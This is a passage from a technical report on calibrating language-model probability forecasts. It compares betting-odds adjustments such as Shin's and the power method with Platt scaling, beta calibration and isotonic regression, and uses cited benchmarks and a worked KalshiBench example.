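| Proportional | 82.4% | 17.6% |
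| Power (*k* = 0.76) | 76.3% | 23.7% |
| Shin | 77.5% | 22.5% |

Shin's formula gives its answer only with an insider share of about −14%. A negative share of bettors is meaningless, so the result is worth considering only because it equals the average of the two estimates of success, 70% and 85%. The power method requires an exponent below 1, which raises both forecasts, the smaller one by a much larger proportion.

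The choice of method makes a much larger difference to small probabilities. If a model gives 90% to success and 2% to failure, the proportional method raises the 2% to 2.2%, Shin's method to 6% and the power method to 6.9%. The user would have to decide whether the missing eight points belong mostly to success or are evidence that the model underrates failure, and the two probabilities aren't enough to decide this. Cho and Koshiyama's data doesn't help, because the scenarios have no outcomes and Cho and Koshiyama chose ones with plausible probabilities between 20% and 80%.

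### What an excess over 1 implies for small probabilities

A sum above 1 at least resembles a bookmaker's, and a model can produce one by hedging toward 50%. With two opposite outcomes, symmetrical hedging leaves the sum at 1, because a model that turns 5% into 10% also turns 95% into 90%. With several outcomes, most of the true chances are below 50%, so hedging raises more probabilities than it lowers and can push the sum above 1.

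The table gives an example with five candidates. The model hedges by dividing the log-odds of each candidate's true chance by 1.5, and its stated probabilities sum to 1.23.

| True chance | Stated | Proportional | Power | Shin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 63.8% | 51.7% | 58.3% | 56.0% |
| 15% | 23.9% | 19.4% | 18.0% | 19.2% |
| 8% | 16.4% | 13.3% | 11.5% | 12.3% |
| 5% | 12.3% | 10.0% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
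| 2% | 6.9% | 5.6% | 4.1% | 3.9% |

All three methods move the forecasts for the four weaker candidates in the right direction, but not far enough. The power and Shin methods lower the last candidate's chance from 6.9% to about 4%, while the true chance is 2%. All three methods make the error worse for the leading candidate, because the model had already understated that candidate's chance and they lower it further.

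The same will happen whenever a hedging model's answers sum to more than 1 and one outcome has a true chance above 50%. When the booksum is above 1, each of the three methods lowers every quote. This is appropriate for bookmakers' quotes, which usually overstate the chances of both the favorite and the outsiders. But a hedging model's forecast for such a strong favorite is already too low, so correcting its forecasts requires a method that can raise some while lowering others.

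The excess may also come from the leading candidates alone. In the example of five candidates at 60%, 50%, 10%, 5% and 3%, the true chances might be 45%, 37%, 10%, 5% and 3%. The model's forecasts are then too high for the two leaders, perhaps because a separate search on each turned up mostly favorable news, and correct for the rest. The proportional method cuts the last candidate from 3% to 2.3%, the power method to 1.0% and Shin's to 0.7%. A user insuring against that candidate's victory would be better off with the original 3%.

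A sum of 1.28 therefore means that the forecasts in the set are too high on average, but it doesn't show which ones. Li and colleagues had one way to check, because they had also asked Jev to spread its probability over the three labels in a single question. The separate answers differed from the answers to that question by an average of 9.1 percentage points. Proportional rescaling corrected the sum but did not bring the two sets of answers closer together, as the average difference was then 9.6 points.

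### Causes of the betting bias and their counterparts in models

The betting methods might still work for model forecasts if the models' bias had the same cause as the favorite-longshot bias. *A Method for Winning at Lotteries* (2018) lists seven proposed causes of the favorite-longshot bias, including insiders, a taste for risk, poor estimates of probability, differing beliefs and the market power of bookmakers.

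Nobody bets against a model's forecasts, so there is no need to shade them as protection against insiders. The Shin formula will still return an insider share (6.3% for the hedging example above), but this figure is only another measure of how far the sum exceeds 1.

A model also doesn't earn a margin. The sums of its probabilities seem to depend partly on training, since Cho and Koshiyama found that they changed when developers turned base models, which only continue text, into chat models. The sums fell in all five Qwen models tested (from 1.16 to 1.02 in Qwen3-8B, for example) and rose in all four Llama models (from 0.94 to 1.19 in Llama-3.2-3B). Among the football bookmakers in Goto and colleagues' data, a higher margin went with a larger bias, so the margin gave the power method information about the bias. There is no evidence of a similar relationship in models, and the changes in their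 sums from one wording to another make it less likely.

A taste for risk doesn't explain errors in model forecasts either. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe distinguish the two main explanations: misperception concerns errors in the probabilities, while love of risk concerns which traders buy longshots and what return they accept. Someone who knows that a horse has a 1% chance may still choose to pay 2 cents for a ticket worth 1 cent. A model asked for a probability isn't buying anything, so even a taste for risk would give it no reason to overstate the probability.

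Misperception carries over to models, since they can overestimate small chances just as bettors can. But it describes the error more than it explains it, and it doesn't connect the error to the booksum. If a model misjudges a 1% chance as 5% and states 95% for the opposite, its probabilities still sum to 100%.

Bürgi and colleagues explain Kalshi's prices with a model in which traders disagree about an event's chances. Traders with the most extreme beliefs accept others' offers instead of waiting for a better price, so they pay more and earn less. Disagreement alone didn't account for the losses on both sides of the trade, so the model also assumes that traders have a small tendency to overstate low probabilities.

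*Fair Odds for Noisy Probabilities* (Nash, 2018) derives the bias without any such tendency. A buyer and a seller each have a noisy but unbiased estimate, and they bet at odds based on the average of the two. Suppose the true chance is 40%. If the average estimate is 30%, the odds are 3.33 and the seller loses, on average, 33 cents per dollar staked. If it is 50%, the odds are 2 and the seller gains only 20 cents. Errors of the same size don't cancel, so on unlikely outcomes the seller needs a price above the average estimate to break even. Repeated runs of a model can be noisy in the same way, but they don't bet against each other, and a plain average of unbiased runs stays unbiased.

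Noise can also affect a single forecaster. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) explains several biases in human judgment by random errors in recalling past cases. Suppose each recalled case has a 5% chance of being misread. An event that happened in a fraction *p* of cases then seems to have happened in 0.95*p* + 0.05(1−*p*) of them, or 0.05 + 0.9*p*. This overstates small fractions and understates large ones. The estimates for two opposite outcomes still sum to 1 because the errors cancel, but the estimates for five outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, sum to 5 × 0.05 + 0.9, or 1.15.

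People's judgments show this pattern, and so do GPT-5.1's forecasts, with sums of 1.03 for pairs and 1.28 for larger sets. The account would also explain why averaging ten runs helped so little with the larger sets, since averaging removes the scatter but not the pull toward the middle. Other evidence fits the account less well. In Andrews and Sarkar's study, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time, so random variation explains little of its incoherence. The sums of Jev's pairs of opposites deviated from 1 about five times as much as variation between repeated answers would produce.

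Even where noise explains why a model's probabilities sum to more than 1, it doesn't justify lowering a stated 5%. Noise can make forecasts look too moderate when grouped by true chance and too extreme when grouped by stated probability, as Erev and colleagues found with human judgments. Events the model puts at 5% can therefore happen more than 5% of the time, even though its probabilities sum to more than 1.

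### Tests of probability weighting

Several studies test whether language models distort probabilities as people do according to prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options. Part of the theory is that people give small probabilities too much weight. These studies don't bear directly on correcting forecasts, because they don't measure forecast errors.

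*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) uses a classic question in which the model chooses between a 0.001 chance of $5,000 and a sure $5. The two are worth the same on average, so preferring the gamble suggests that the model overweights the small chance. The prompt states the probability, so the model doesn't have to estimate it.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, fitted a probability-weighting curve to seven models' choices between lotteries. The curve gives small probabilities too much weight when its parameter γ is below 1, and too little when γ is above 1. The estimates ran from 0.58 for Mistral-7B to 3.6 for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.69 for people. At these values, a 5% chance counts as about 14% in Mistral's choices, 11% in people's and almost nothing in Qwen's. Prospect theory also described two of the seven models poorly. The models therefore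 share no common distortion that a standard correction could reverse.

Larger and newer models may not distort given probabilities much. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models choices between gambles and found two groups. Frontier reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose much as someone maximizing the average payoff would, with correlations of 0.86 or more. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 had correlations below 0.5 and changed their choices with the order and framing of the options.

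A model that passes these tests can still forecast badly. GPT-5.1 was one of the models that chose almost perfectly between gambles with known chances, but its forecast probabilities for sets of alternatives summed to 1.28. Cho and Koshiyama found a similar contrast within one benchmark. When a scenario included the chance of success, all the models repeated it correctly and their pairs summed to 1. The sums deviated from 1 only when the models had to work out the probability themselves.

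## Recalibrating against resolved questions

To recalibrate a model's forecasts, a user collects forecasts whose questions have resolved, fits a curve that maps each stated probability to how often such events happened, and applies the curve to new forecasts. The betting-odds methods leave a lone 5% forecast unchanged and lower every forecast in a set that sums to more than 1. Recalibration can change a lone forecast, and can raise some forecasts in a set while lowering others, because it bases the correction on past outcomes instead of the sum of the probabilities.

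### Four ways to fit the curve

Platt scaling fits a straight line on the log-odds scale, as Le did for prediction-market prices:

corrected log-odds = *a* × (log-odds of *p*) + *b*

A logistic regression of the outcomes on the forecasts' log-odds gives the slope *a* and intercept *b* with the best average log score on the resolved questions. A slope above 1 corrects hedging, and a slope below 1 corrects overconfidence. The intercept moves all the log-odds up or down by the same amount, which also affects which forecast the curve leaves unchanged. With a slope of 1.5, that forecast is 50% if the intercept is 0 and about 17% if the intercept is 0.8. A user would need an intercept to correct a bias like that of Griffith's racetrack bettors, whose curve crossed the diagonal at 16%.

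The straight line is an assumption. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) explains that it follows if the scores of events that happened and the scores of events that did not are each normally distributed, with the same variance. Forecasts may not meet this condition.

Slope-only scaling sets the intercept to zero, so it leaves 50% unchanged and corrects the two ends of the scale symmetrically. Machine-learning papers usually call it temperature scaling, where the temperature is 1/*a*.

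Beta calibration gives each end its own slope:

corrected log-odds = *a* ln *p* − *b* ln(1−*p*) + *c*

*a* controls the correction when *p* is small, because ln(1−*p*) is then close to zero, and *b* controls it when *p* is close to 1. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) lists the simpler methods as special cases, namely Platt scaling (*a* = *b*) and the slope-only form (*a* = *b* and *c* = 0). *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026) recommends beta calibration for asymmetric distortions.

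Lu's models had such a distortion, since their small probabilities were about right but their large ones were too high. The table shows an invented example of this pattern, with equal numbers of resolved forecasts at each of five stated probabilities. The frequencies follow a beta curve (*a* = 1, *b* = 0.6, *c* = 0), so beta calibration would recover them exactly.

| Stated probability | Frequency of events | Slope only (0.76) | Platt scaling (0.78, intercept −0.39) |
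|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.9% | 9.7% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 18.6% | 25.9% | 18.7% |
| 50% | 43.1% | 50.0% | 40.5% |
| 80% | 67.8% | 74.1% | 66.8% |
| 95% | 85.1% | 90.3% | 87.2% |

The slope-only correction nearly doubles a 5% forecast that was already right, because errors above 50% force a low slope and the curve has to be symmetrical around 50%. Platt scaling distorts this forecast much less, but still raises it by about a third.

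Isotonic regression, which Dimitriadis and colleagues use for reliability diagrams, fits a step function to the outcomes without assuming a formula for the curve. It sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and starts with each outcome as its own step, at 0 or 1. Whenever a step is lower than the one before it, it merges the two and averages their outcomes. The height of each remaining step is the frequency of events in one group of forecasts. Given enough data, isotonic regression can reproduce any rising curve, including all five frequencies in the table.

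Some studies fit Platt scaling to the probability itself instead of its log-odds, so that the corrected log-odds are *Ap* + *B*. This restricts corrected forecasts to a fixed range. With *A* = 5 and *B* = −2.5, for instance, a stated 0% becomes 7.6% and a stated 100% becomes 92.4%. This version also can't leave calibrated forecasts unchanged, whereas Platt scaling on log-odds can, with a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. The survey lists this ability among the advantages of beta calibration.

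### Thin data in the tail

Platt scaling fitted to mid-range forecasts will still produce a corrected value for a 5% forecast, but that value is uncertain. Suppose a calibrated model has made 200 forecasts, all of 20% or 80%. The fitted slope has a standard error of about 0.13, so it will usually fall between 0.75 and 1.25. Over that range, the corrected value of a 20% forecast varies from 26% to 15%, a factor of less than two, while that of a 5% forecast varies from 9.9% to 2.5%, a factor of four.

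Even an exact slope can mislead if the calibration curve bends. For example, a model may hedge between 20% and 80% but be accurate at 5%. A user with few small-probability forecasts would not notice this and would apply the mid-range slope to them. Beta calibration can allow for the difference, but it needs many small-probability forecasts because its low-end slope depends mainly on them.

Isotonic regression fails more obviously. If a calibrated model's lowest forecast is 1% and it makes 100 of them, there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens. Isotonic regression then corrects 1% to 0%, and the log score is infinite if a later event with a 1% forecast does happen. The user can set a minimum of, say, 0.1%, but that number doesn't come from the data.

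Corrected forecasts can have a low calibration error without being useful. *Knowing the Store* (2026), a study of memory systems for AI agents, rescaled a model's scores for 588 questions, only 35 of which were positive cases. Under cross-validation, isotonic regression reduced the calibration error from 0.174 to 0.015, and a logistic curve reduced it to 0.003. Giving every question the base rate of 5.95% would have reduced it to zero. The Brier score is more informative here. It was 0.0519 after rescaling, compared with 0.0560 for the constant forecast.

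In the extreme case, a model's forecasts contain almost no information, so the best slope is close to zero and the curve turns every forecast into roughly the overall frequency of events. Something like this seems to have happened in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), which compared four recalibration methods on nine datasets. Platt scaling and beta calibration often reduced the calibration error from above 0.4 to below 0.03, further than isotonic regression and temperature scaling did, but the Brier scores stayed high.

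### The fitted betting exponent is Platt scaling

For a question with two outcomes, Goto and colleagues' betting regression raises both probabilities to a fitted exponent and divides by the sum:

*p*′ = *p*^*a* / [*p*^*a* + (1−*p*)^*a*]

The corrected probability of the other outcome has the same denominator, which cancels in the ratio of the two:

*p*′/(1−*p*′) = [*p*/(1−*p*)]^*a*

Taking logarithms gives

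log-odds of *p*′ = *a* × (log-odds of *p*)

This is Platt scaling with slope *a* and no intercept. Alur and colleagues give an equivalent derivation and show that multiplying *p*^*a* by a constant *d* in both places adds an intercept of ln *d*.

With several outcomes, the betting formula is temperature scaling. A classifier typically gives each class a score *z* and converts the scores into probabilities with *e*^*z*/Σ*e*^*z*. Temperature scaling first divides every score by a fitted number *T*. If the scores are the logarithms of the quotes *q*, then *e*^(ln *q*/*T*) equals *q*^(1/*T*), and the probabilities are

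*q*^(1/*T*) / Σ*q*^(1/*T*)

This is Goto and colleagues' formula with an exponent of 1/*T*. Betting researchers who estimate an exponent from results are therefore doing standard recalibration.

The exponents fitted to football bookmakers were around 1.1. Alur and colleagues used a larger one, √3 (about 1.73), for a language model, though 2.27 would have fit their data best.

| Stated probability | Exponent 1.1 | Exponent 1.73 | Exponent 2.27 |
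|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 39.0% | 33.1% | 28.5% |
| 20% | 17.9% | 8.3% | 4.1% |
| 5% | 3.8% | 0.6% | 0.13% |
| 1% | 0.63% | 0.035% | 0.003% |

The correction at 40% is so small that a football bettor would hardly notice it. At 5%, it is about as large as the favorite-longshot bias on Kalshi. The exponent of 1.73 lowers a 5% risk to 1 in 165 and a 1% risk to about 1 in 2,900. Someone deciding whether to buy insurance would need strong evidence before acting on those numbers.

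### A comparison of corrections on one benchmark

Alur and colleagues compared several corrections on a set of ForecastBench questions. Without correction, the average of ten forecasts per question had a Brier score of 0.1140. The table gives the scores after correction. To correct each forecast for the third column, they fitted the curves to all the other questions in the set. For the last column, they fitted the curves to an older benchmark.

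| Correction | Slope fixed at √3 | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on another benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Average log-odds times a constant | 0.1085 | – | – |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Linear regression | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

The fixed slope improved the score by 5.6%, and fitting the slope to the benchmark added very little. (The improvement may be somewhat overstated. Alur and colleagues report the same 0.1076 for their complete system, in which a supervisor agent had already lowered the score to 0.1125 before any correction. If the figure in the table includes the supervisor's work, the slope accounts for 0.0049 of the gain and not 0.0064.)

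Platt scaling kept only about half of its gain when fitted on other questions, and isotonic regression only about a seventh. A flexible curve can fit accidents of its data that don't recur elsewhere, though this disadvantage shrinks with more data. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) recalibrated forecasts from markets, human crowds and statistical models on 4,974 questions, using only outcomes known at the time. Isotonic regression and Platt scaling scored almost the same, at 0.07556 and 0.07573.

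The gains in the AIA test came mostly from the middle of the scale, with the largest for forecasts of 60–80% and the next largest for those of 20–40%. This is almost inevitable with the Brier score. If an event does not happen, lowering its forecast from 30% to 19% improves the score by 0.055, while lowering it from 5% to 0.6% improves it by only 0.0025. So the test is good evidence for sharpening a 30% forecast but very weak evidence for lowering 5% to 0.6%. Lowering 5% to 0.6% improves the average Brier score only if events forecast at 5% happen less than 2.8% of the time, and the average log score only if they happen less than 2.1% of the time.

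Recalibration also improved human forecasts. ForecastBench includes forecasts by superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and Alur and colleagues used the median for each question. The best slope for those medians was 1.72. Superforecasters have not been trained to please human raters, so a slope well above 1 need not mean that such training pushed a model's probabilities too close to 50%. The slope may instead result from combining several forecasts.

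### Where the slope of √3 comes from

Alur and colleagues took the value √3 from Neyman and Roughgarden's *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021), a theoretical paper on combining forecasts. They chose it over 2.27, which fit better, to avoid tailoring their system to one benchmark. The formula comes from a 2014 paper by Baron and colleagues, who averaged the log-odds of several forecasts and multiplied the result by a constant. Alur and colleagues show that this amounts to Platt scaling of a geometric mean of the forecasts.

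Neyman and Roughgarden consider experts who each hold part of the evidence. As with the two forecasting agents described earlier, a plain average gives too little weight to separate pieces of evidence, so it should move further from the prior, the probability one would give before hearing any of the experts. Its distance from the prior should be multiplied by 1 if all *k* experts have read the same report, and by *k* if each has an independent piece of evidence and the pieces add up.

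Someone who doesn't know which case applies has to compromise, which limits the improvement they can guarantee. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that with *k* experts, no constant factor can guarantee more than 4*k*/(*k*+1)² of the possible improvement over the prior. For ten experts, that is 33%. Ten runs of one model have the same training and often the same search results, so they probably overlap a great deal. This suggests using a factor closer to 1 than ten independent experts would need.

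The theory also pushes forecasts away from the prior, as Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), makes explicit, whereas Platt scaling with a slope but no intercept pushes them away from 50%. The two can move a forecast in opposite directions. Suppose events of some kind happen 5% of the time, and the experts' average forecast for one of them is 20% because they have found evidence that it is unusually likely. Multiplying the forecast's distance from the prior by √3 raises the forecast to 31%, while Platt scaling with a slope of √3 lowers it to 8%. Fitting an intercept would at least replace 50% with a point estimated from the data.

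### The same slope on single forecasts

Yuan and colleagues applied the slope of √3 to GPT-5.1's forecasts for their 1,587 ForecastBench questions and the related questions they had generated. This adjustment made three of their four measures worse.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.1517 | 0.1542 | +1.7% |
| Squared deviation from 1, pairs of opposites | 0.0468 | 0.0756 | +61% |
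| Squared deviation from 1, three or more alternatives | 0.2237 | 0.2126 | −5% |
| Narrower events rated likelier than broader ones | 0.0186 | 0.0196 | +5% |

The most likely reason is that these were single forecasts. Yuan and colleagues describe the input as an average of several runs, but 0.1517 is the score of one run per question, and the average of ten runs scored 0.1417. Random error makes some single forecasts too extreme, while an average can be too cautious, so a slope that suits the average of ten runs can be wrong for the individual runs. Applying √3 to the ten-run average would have tested this directly, but Yuan and colleagues do not report that test.

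GPT-5.1's larger forecasts also seem to have been too high. Multiplying every forecast by 0.95 improved the Brier score by 1.2%, which can happen only if the forecasts were too high on average when each is weighted by its size. A slope of √3 raises every forecast that is already above 50%, so it would have added to the error. The prompt probably isn't the cause, because it included a warning that scoring would penalize overconfidence, which should have made the forecasts more cautious and a steep slope more useful. The models also differed, since the AIA system ran on OpenAI's older o3 by default.

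The large increase for pairs of opposites follows from the shape of the curve. A slope of √3 stretches the scale between 24% and 76% and compresses it outside that range. If a model gives an event a 40% chance and its opposite 70%, the pair sums to 1.10. The correction changes these to 33% and 81%, which sum to 1.14, so the squared deviation from 1 about doubles. Sets of three or more alternatives improved slightly because their sums had been too high and most of their forecasts were presumably below 50%, where the correction lowers them.

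### Corrections that depend on the question

A single curve adjusts all 97% forecasts equally, though only some should be more extreme. Alur and colleagues quote o3's reasoning about whether a swimming world record would survive another month. The record had stood for 14 years, which implies a chance of about 99.4%, but the model lowered its answer to 97% to allow for unknown risks. A slope of √3 raises that to 99.8%, close to the estimate from the record's history. The same curve would also raise a 97% election forecast to 99.8%, even though there may be no comparable history to support the change.

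One remedy is to fit part of the curve separately for each kind of question. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, does this for the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, an agent that keeps a running probability and a written summary of the evidence as it searches. ForecastBench draws its questions from nine sources, including prediction markets, economic databases and Wikipedia. Murphy's hierarchical Platt scaling uses one slope and one intercept for all of them and adds an offset for each source:

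corrected log-odds = *a* × (log-odds of *p*) + *b* + δ for the source

The fit penalizes large offsets, so a source with few resolved questions stays close to the common curve. The offsets are useful if errors differ by source. Murphy found that the agent tended to be overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on those from DBnomics, an economic database.

Setting an offset for each source could keep forecasts extreme where nearly all of a source's questions resolve the same way, but these sources mix questions that resolve very differently. In ForecastBench, Wikipedia questions about new vaccines almost never resolve "yes", while those about whether swimming records will survive resolve "yes" 99% of the time. A negative offset for Wikipedia would improve the vaccine forecasts but worsen the swimming ones. Grouping by type of question would avoid this conflict but leave fewer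 outcomes per group.

The measured gains were small. For an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Murphy found no statistically clear overall improvement from calibration. In preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, ordinary Platt scaling raised the Brier Index by 0.7 points when the model was given market prices and by 1.5 when it was not, while the hierarchical version raised it by 1.0 and 1.8. (The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier), so a rise from 70 to 71 means the Brier score falls from 0.090 to 0.084.) These figures may overstate the gains, because forecasts for the same question at other dates could remain in the fitting data. The agent also limits its submissions to between 2% and 98%, so the results provide little evidence about more extreme forecasts.

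Tiwari and colleagues combine model forecasts with market prices and other outside forecasts, using weights fitted to all sources together and weights fitted to each source alone. To decide how far to trust a source's own history, they give its own weights a share of *n*/(*n*+50), where *n* is its number of resolved questions, and give the common weights the rest. The two sets count equally at 50 questions. The system makes no adjustment until 150 questions have resolved overall. The same weighting rule could be used for slopes and intercepts.

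Another remedy is to correct forecasts with a second model that also takes the question as input. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model of about a billion parameters to take a question and another model's forecast and return a distribution over the event's probability. The mean of the distribution is the corrected forecast, and its width measures the calibrator's uncertainty. They call the method the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator because the distribution is a mixture of five beta distributions.

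The calibrator can't learn from outcomes alone how wide the distribution should be. Beta distributions with parameters (30, 20) and (3, 2) both have a mean of 60%, so they fit any yes-or-no outcome equally well, although the second is much wider. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the calibrator to match the spread of human forecasts on Metaculus and of prices over time on Polymarket. They used 7,824 questions for training, 1,917 later ones for choosing settings and fitting the Platt and isotonic curves, and 1,614 later still for testing. The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 4.

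| Forecasts | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.104 | 0.146 |
| Average of three runs | 0.100 | 0.143 |
| Platt scaling | 0.034 | 0.129 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.038 | 0.129 |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.027 | 0.125 |

Platt scaling, which fits only two numbers, achieved most of the improvement. The calibrator's advantage over Platt scaling was small, and its calibration error varied by about 0.006 between training runs. But the calibrator also improved discrimination, which a rising curve can barely change. The chance that an event that happened had received a higher forecast than one that did not rose from 72.3% to 74.2%. For the weaker model Qwen3-8B, Platt scaling left a calibration error of 0.094, compared with 0.054 for isotonic regression and 0.050 for the calibrator. Dai and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to the raw probabilities,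 which may have made it less effective.

The more important difference appeared on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, where the same corrections were applied without refitting. Qwen3-32B's own forecasts had a calibration error of 0.097 on these questions. Platt scaling raised it to 0.148 and isotonic regression to 0.141, while the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator lowered it to 0.059. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern. One likely cause is that questions resolved "yes" more often on Kalshi than on the sites used for fitting, so the Platt and isotonic curves pushed the forecasts too low. The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator takes the question as input and can adjust for its type.

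Models that are already well calibrated gain the least from recalibration. When Dai and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3-32B trained on the outcomes of forecasting questions, Platt scaling raised its calibration error from 0.046 to 0.061. Similarly, in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Platt scaling lowered the Brier scores of four untrained models by 0.077 to 0.102, but those of three trained models by only 0.001 to 0.007.

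### Reading confidence from a model's activations

Recalibration normally starts from the number a model writes. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, instead used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations while it reasons. They trained the probes to predict whether the model's answer to an open-ended forecasting question would be correct, so the output is confidence in that answer, not the probability that a given event happens.

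For Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to forecast, the probe's calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. Stated confidence was nearly right below 50% but much too high above it. Answers given with 93% confidence were correct 70% of the time, and those given with 75% confidence were correct only 44% of the time. The gap between the probe and stated confidence was larger for two general-purpose models. The probe's error was 0.054 for GLM-4.7-Flash and 0.102 for GLM-4.5-Air, while the errors for stated confidence were 0.287 and 0.255.

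The comparison gives the probes an advantage, because they were trained on resolved questions while the stated confidence was left uncorrected. For Eternis-Forecaster, the probe and the stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well, so fitting a curve to the stated numbers might have removed most of the difference. A separate test on mathematics problems also suggests this. For a model trained to give calibrated confidence, isotonic regression on the stated numbers reached a calibration error of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143. For GLM-4.5-Air, however, the probe was also clearly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and refitting the stated numbers could not have matched that improvement.

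Probes require access to a model's activations. Companies that sell a model only as an online service generally do not provide that access, so their users have to work with the model's stated probabilities.

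## Choosing a correction and checking that it holds

KalshiBench contains enough published data to try the corrections on real forecasts. Nel gives the number of forecasts each model made in each tenth of the probability scale, their average, and the share of those events that happened. Claude Opus 4.5's 300 forecasts are the best to use because the prompt's ambiguity about "yes" and "no" affected them least.

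### A worked example

The proportional, Shin and power methods return all 300 forecasts unchanged, because each forecast is about a single yes-or-no question. Platt scaling does change them. The fit below is this report's own calculation from Nel's bins. It treats every forecast in a bin as equal to the bin's average and regresses the 300 outcomes on the log-odds of those averages, which gives

corrected log-odds = 0.48 × (log-odds of *p*) − 0.28

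The standard errors are 0.09 for the slope and 0.13 for the intercept. The table compares this curve with the slope of √3 that Alur and colleagues used.

| Average stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Frequency | Slope of √3 | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4% | 36 | 7 | 19.4% | 0.7% | 15.9% |
| 15.1% | 32 | 6 | 18.8% | 4.8% | 24.7% |
| 24.8% | 42 | 14 | 33.3% | 12.8% | 30.6% |
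| 35.9% | 31 | 11 | 35.5% | 26.8% | 36.3% |
| 43.9% | 36 | 12 | 33.3% | 39.5% | 40.1% |
| 56.6% | 34 | 12 | 35.3% | 61.3% | 46.1% |
| 64.1% | 29 | 21 | 72.4% | 73.2% | 49.9% |
| 75.1% | 24 | 13 | 54.2% | 87.1% | 56.2% |
| 85.4% | 16 | 11 | 68.8% | 95.5% | 63.8% |
| 94.6% | 20 | 14 | 70.0% | 99.3% | 75.0% |

The fitted curve changes a stated 5% to 15% and a stated 95% to 76%. For a stated 5% risk of losing $10,000, a user relying on the fitted curve would pay up to about $1,540 for a precaution. The limit would be $500 using the stated 5%, or about $60 if the slope of √3 were applied instead.

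| Forecasts | Log score (nats) | Brier score | Events expected in the lowest bin (7 happened) | Non-events expected in the highest bin (6 occurred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.668 | 0.227 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Slope of √3 | 0.817 | 0.246 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Fitted curve | 0.620 | 0.215 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| 40.3% for every question | 0.674 | 0.241 | 14.5 | 11.9 |

The slope of √3 makes the forecasts worse than predicting the overall frequency of 40.3% for every question. That slope suited the average of several agents that could search, but these forecasts came from one model without news, and its errors were in the opposite direction.

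The fitted curve's scores are too optimistic because the curve was fitted to the same 300 outcomes used to score it. Fitting two numbers to 300 independent outcomes usually overstates the improvement in average log score by about 2/300, or 0.007, which is small compared with the gain of 0.048. The correction for small probabilities also doesn't depend entirely on the seven events in the lowest bin, because a curve fitted to the other nine bins gives 14% for that bin's forecasts.

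The size of the correction is much less certain than its direction. For a stated 5%, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected value runs from about 9.5% to 24%. It would be wider if some of the outcomes shared a cause, which is likely because all the questions resolved within 46 days. Bin averages also hide differences within a bin, so the fit can't show whether a stated 1% and a stated 9% need the same correction.

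The ambiguous prompt also makes the slope uncertain. At least 14 of Claude's numbers above 50 came with the answer "no", and some of these may have been its confidence in "no". If this was true of the 14 highest numbers given to events that did not happen, reversing them raises the slope to 0.78, and a stated 5% becomes 8.5%. More than 14 numbers may need reversing, so a user with the original answers should check which ones do before fitting a correction.

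### The order of decisions

A user should first look for resolved questions of the same type, forecast by the same system, meaning the same model version, prompt, search tools and number of runs in each average. Without such a record, it is best not to correct a forecast for a single question. Correction curves borrowed from elsewhere can make forecasts worse, as the slope of √3 does here and as Dai and colleagues found when they reused a Platt curve on Kalshi questions. Averaging several runs of the model is safer because it doesn't require known outcomes or assume that the forecasts err in a particular direction.

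If the user asked about related outcomes separately and has no past sets to learn from, they can ask again with all the outcomes in one prompt. For a pair of opposites, a reasonable substitute is to average the stated probability of "yes" with one minus the stated probability of "no". For a larger set with no overlapping or missing outcomes, dividing each probability by their sum is the most modest choice, since it assumes nothing about longshots.

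If there are resolved questions, the number with forecasts near 0% or 100% limits what the user can correct. Large errors take fewer forecasts to confirm. By the sample-size formula given earlier, about 50 new forecasts near 5% are enough to detect a true frequency of 15%, but detecting a true frequency of 4% takes about 3,500. Few users will ever have that many, so a user can leave a 5% forecast alone if the proposed correction is only to 4%.

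Platt scaling is the sensible default when most resolved forecasts lie in the middle of the scale. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), which studied models that forecast numerical series, found that recalibration methods performed similarly except when extrapolating to extreme quantiles, where Platt scaling did best. Beta calibration is worth using once there are a few hundred resolved forecasts at each end of the scale, and isotonic regression once there are several hundred or more in the range the user cares about.

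The last decision is about costs. A correction from 5% to 15% changes what a user should do only if the precaution costs between 5% and 15% of the possible loss. If it costs 2%, the user should buy it either way, and the forecast can stay as it is. Someone insuring against rare disasters should also distrust any corrected probability that is lower than the record can support. If none of 50 events at the bottom of the scale happened, their true frequency could still be as high as 5.8%. (Yuan and colleagues used the same calculation, solving (1−*p*)^50 = 0.05, to limit the error rate of the model that checked their generated questions.)

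### Correcting a set of outcomes
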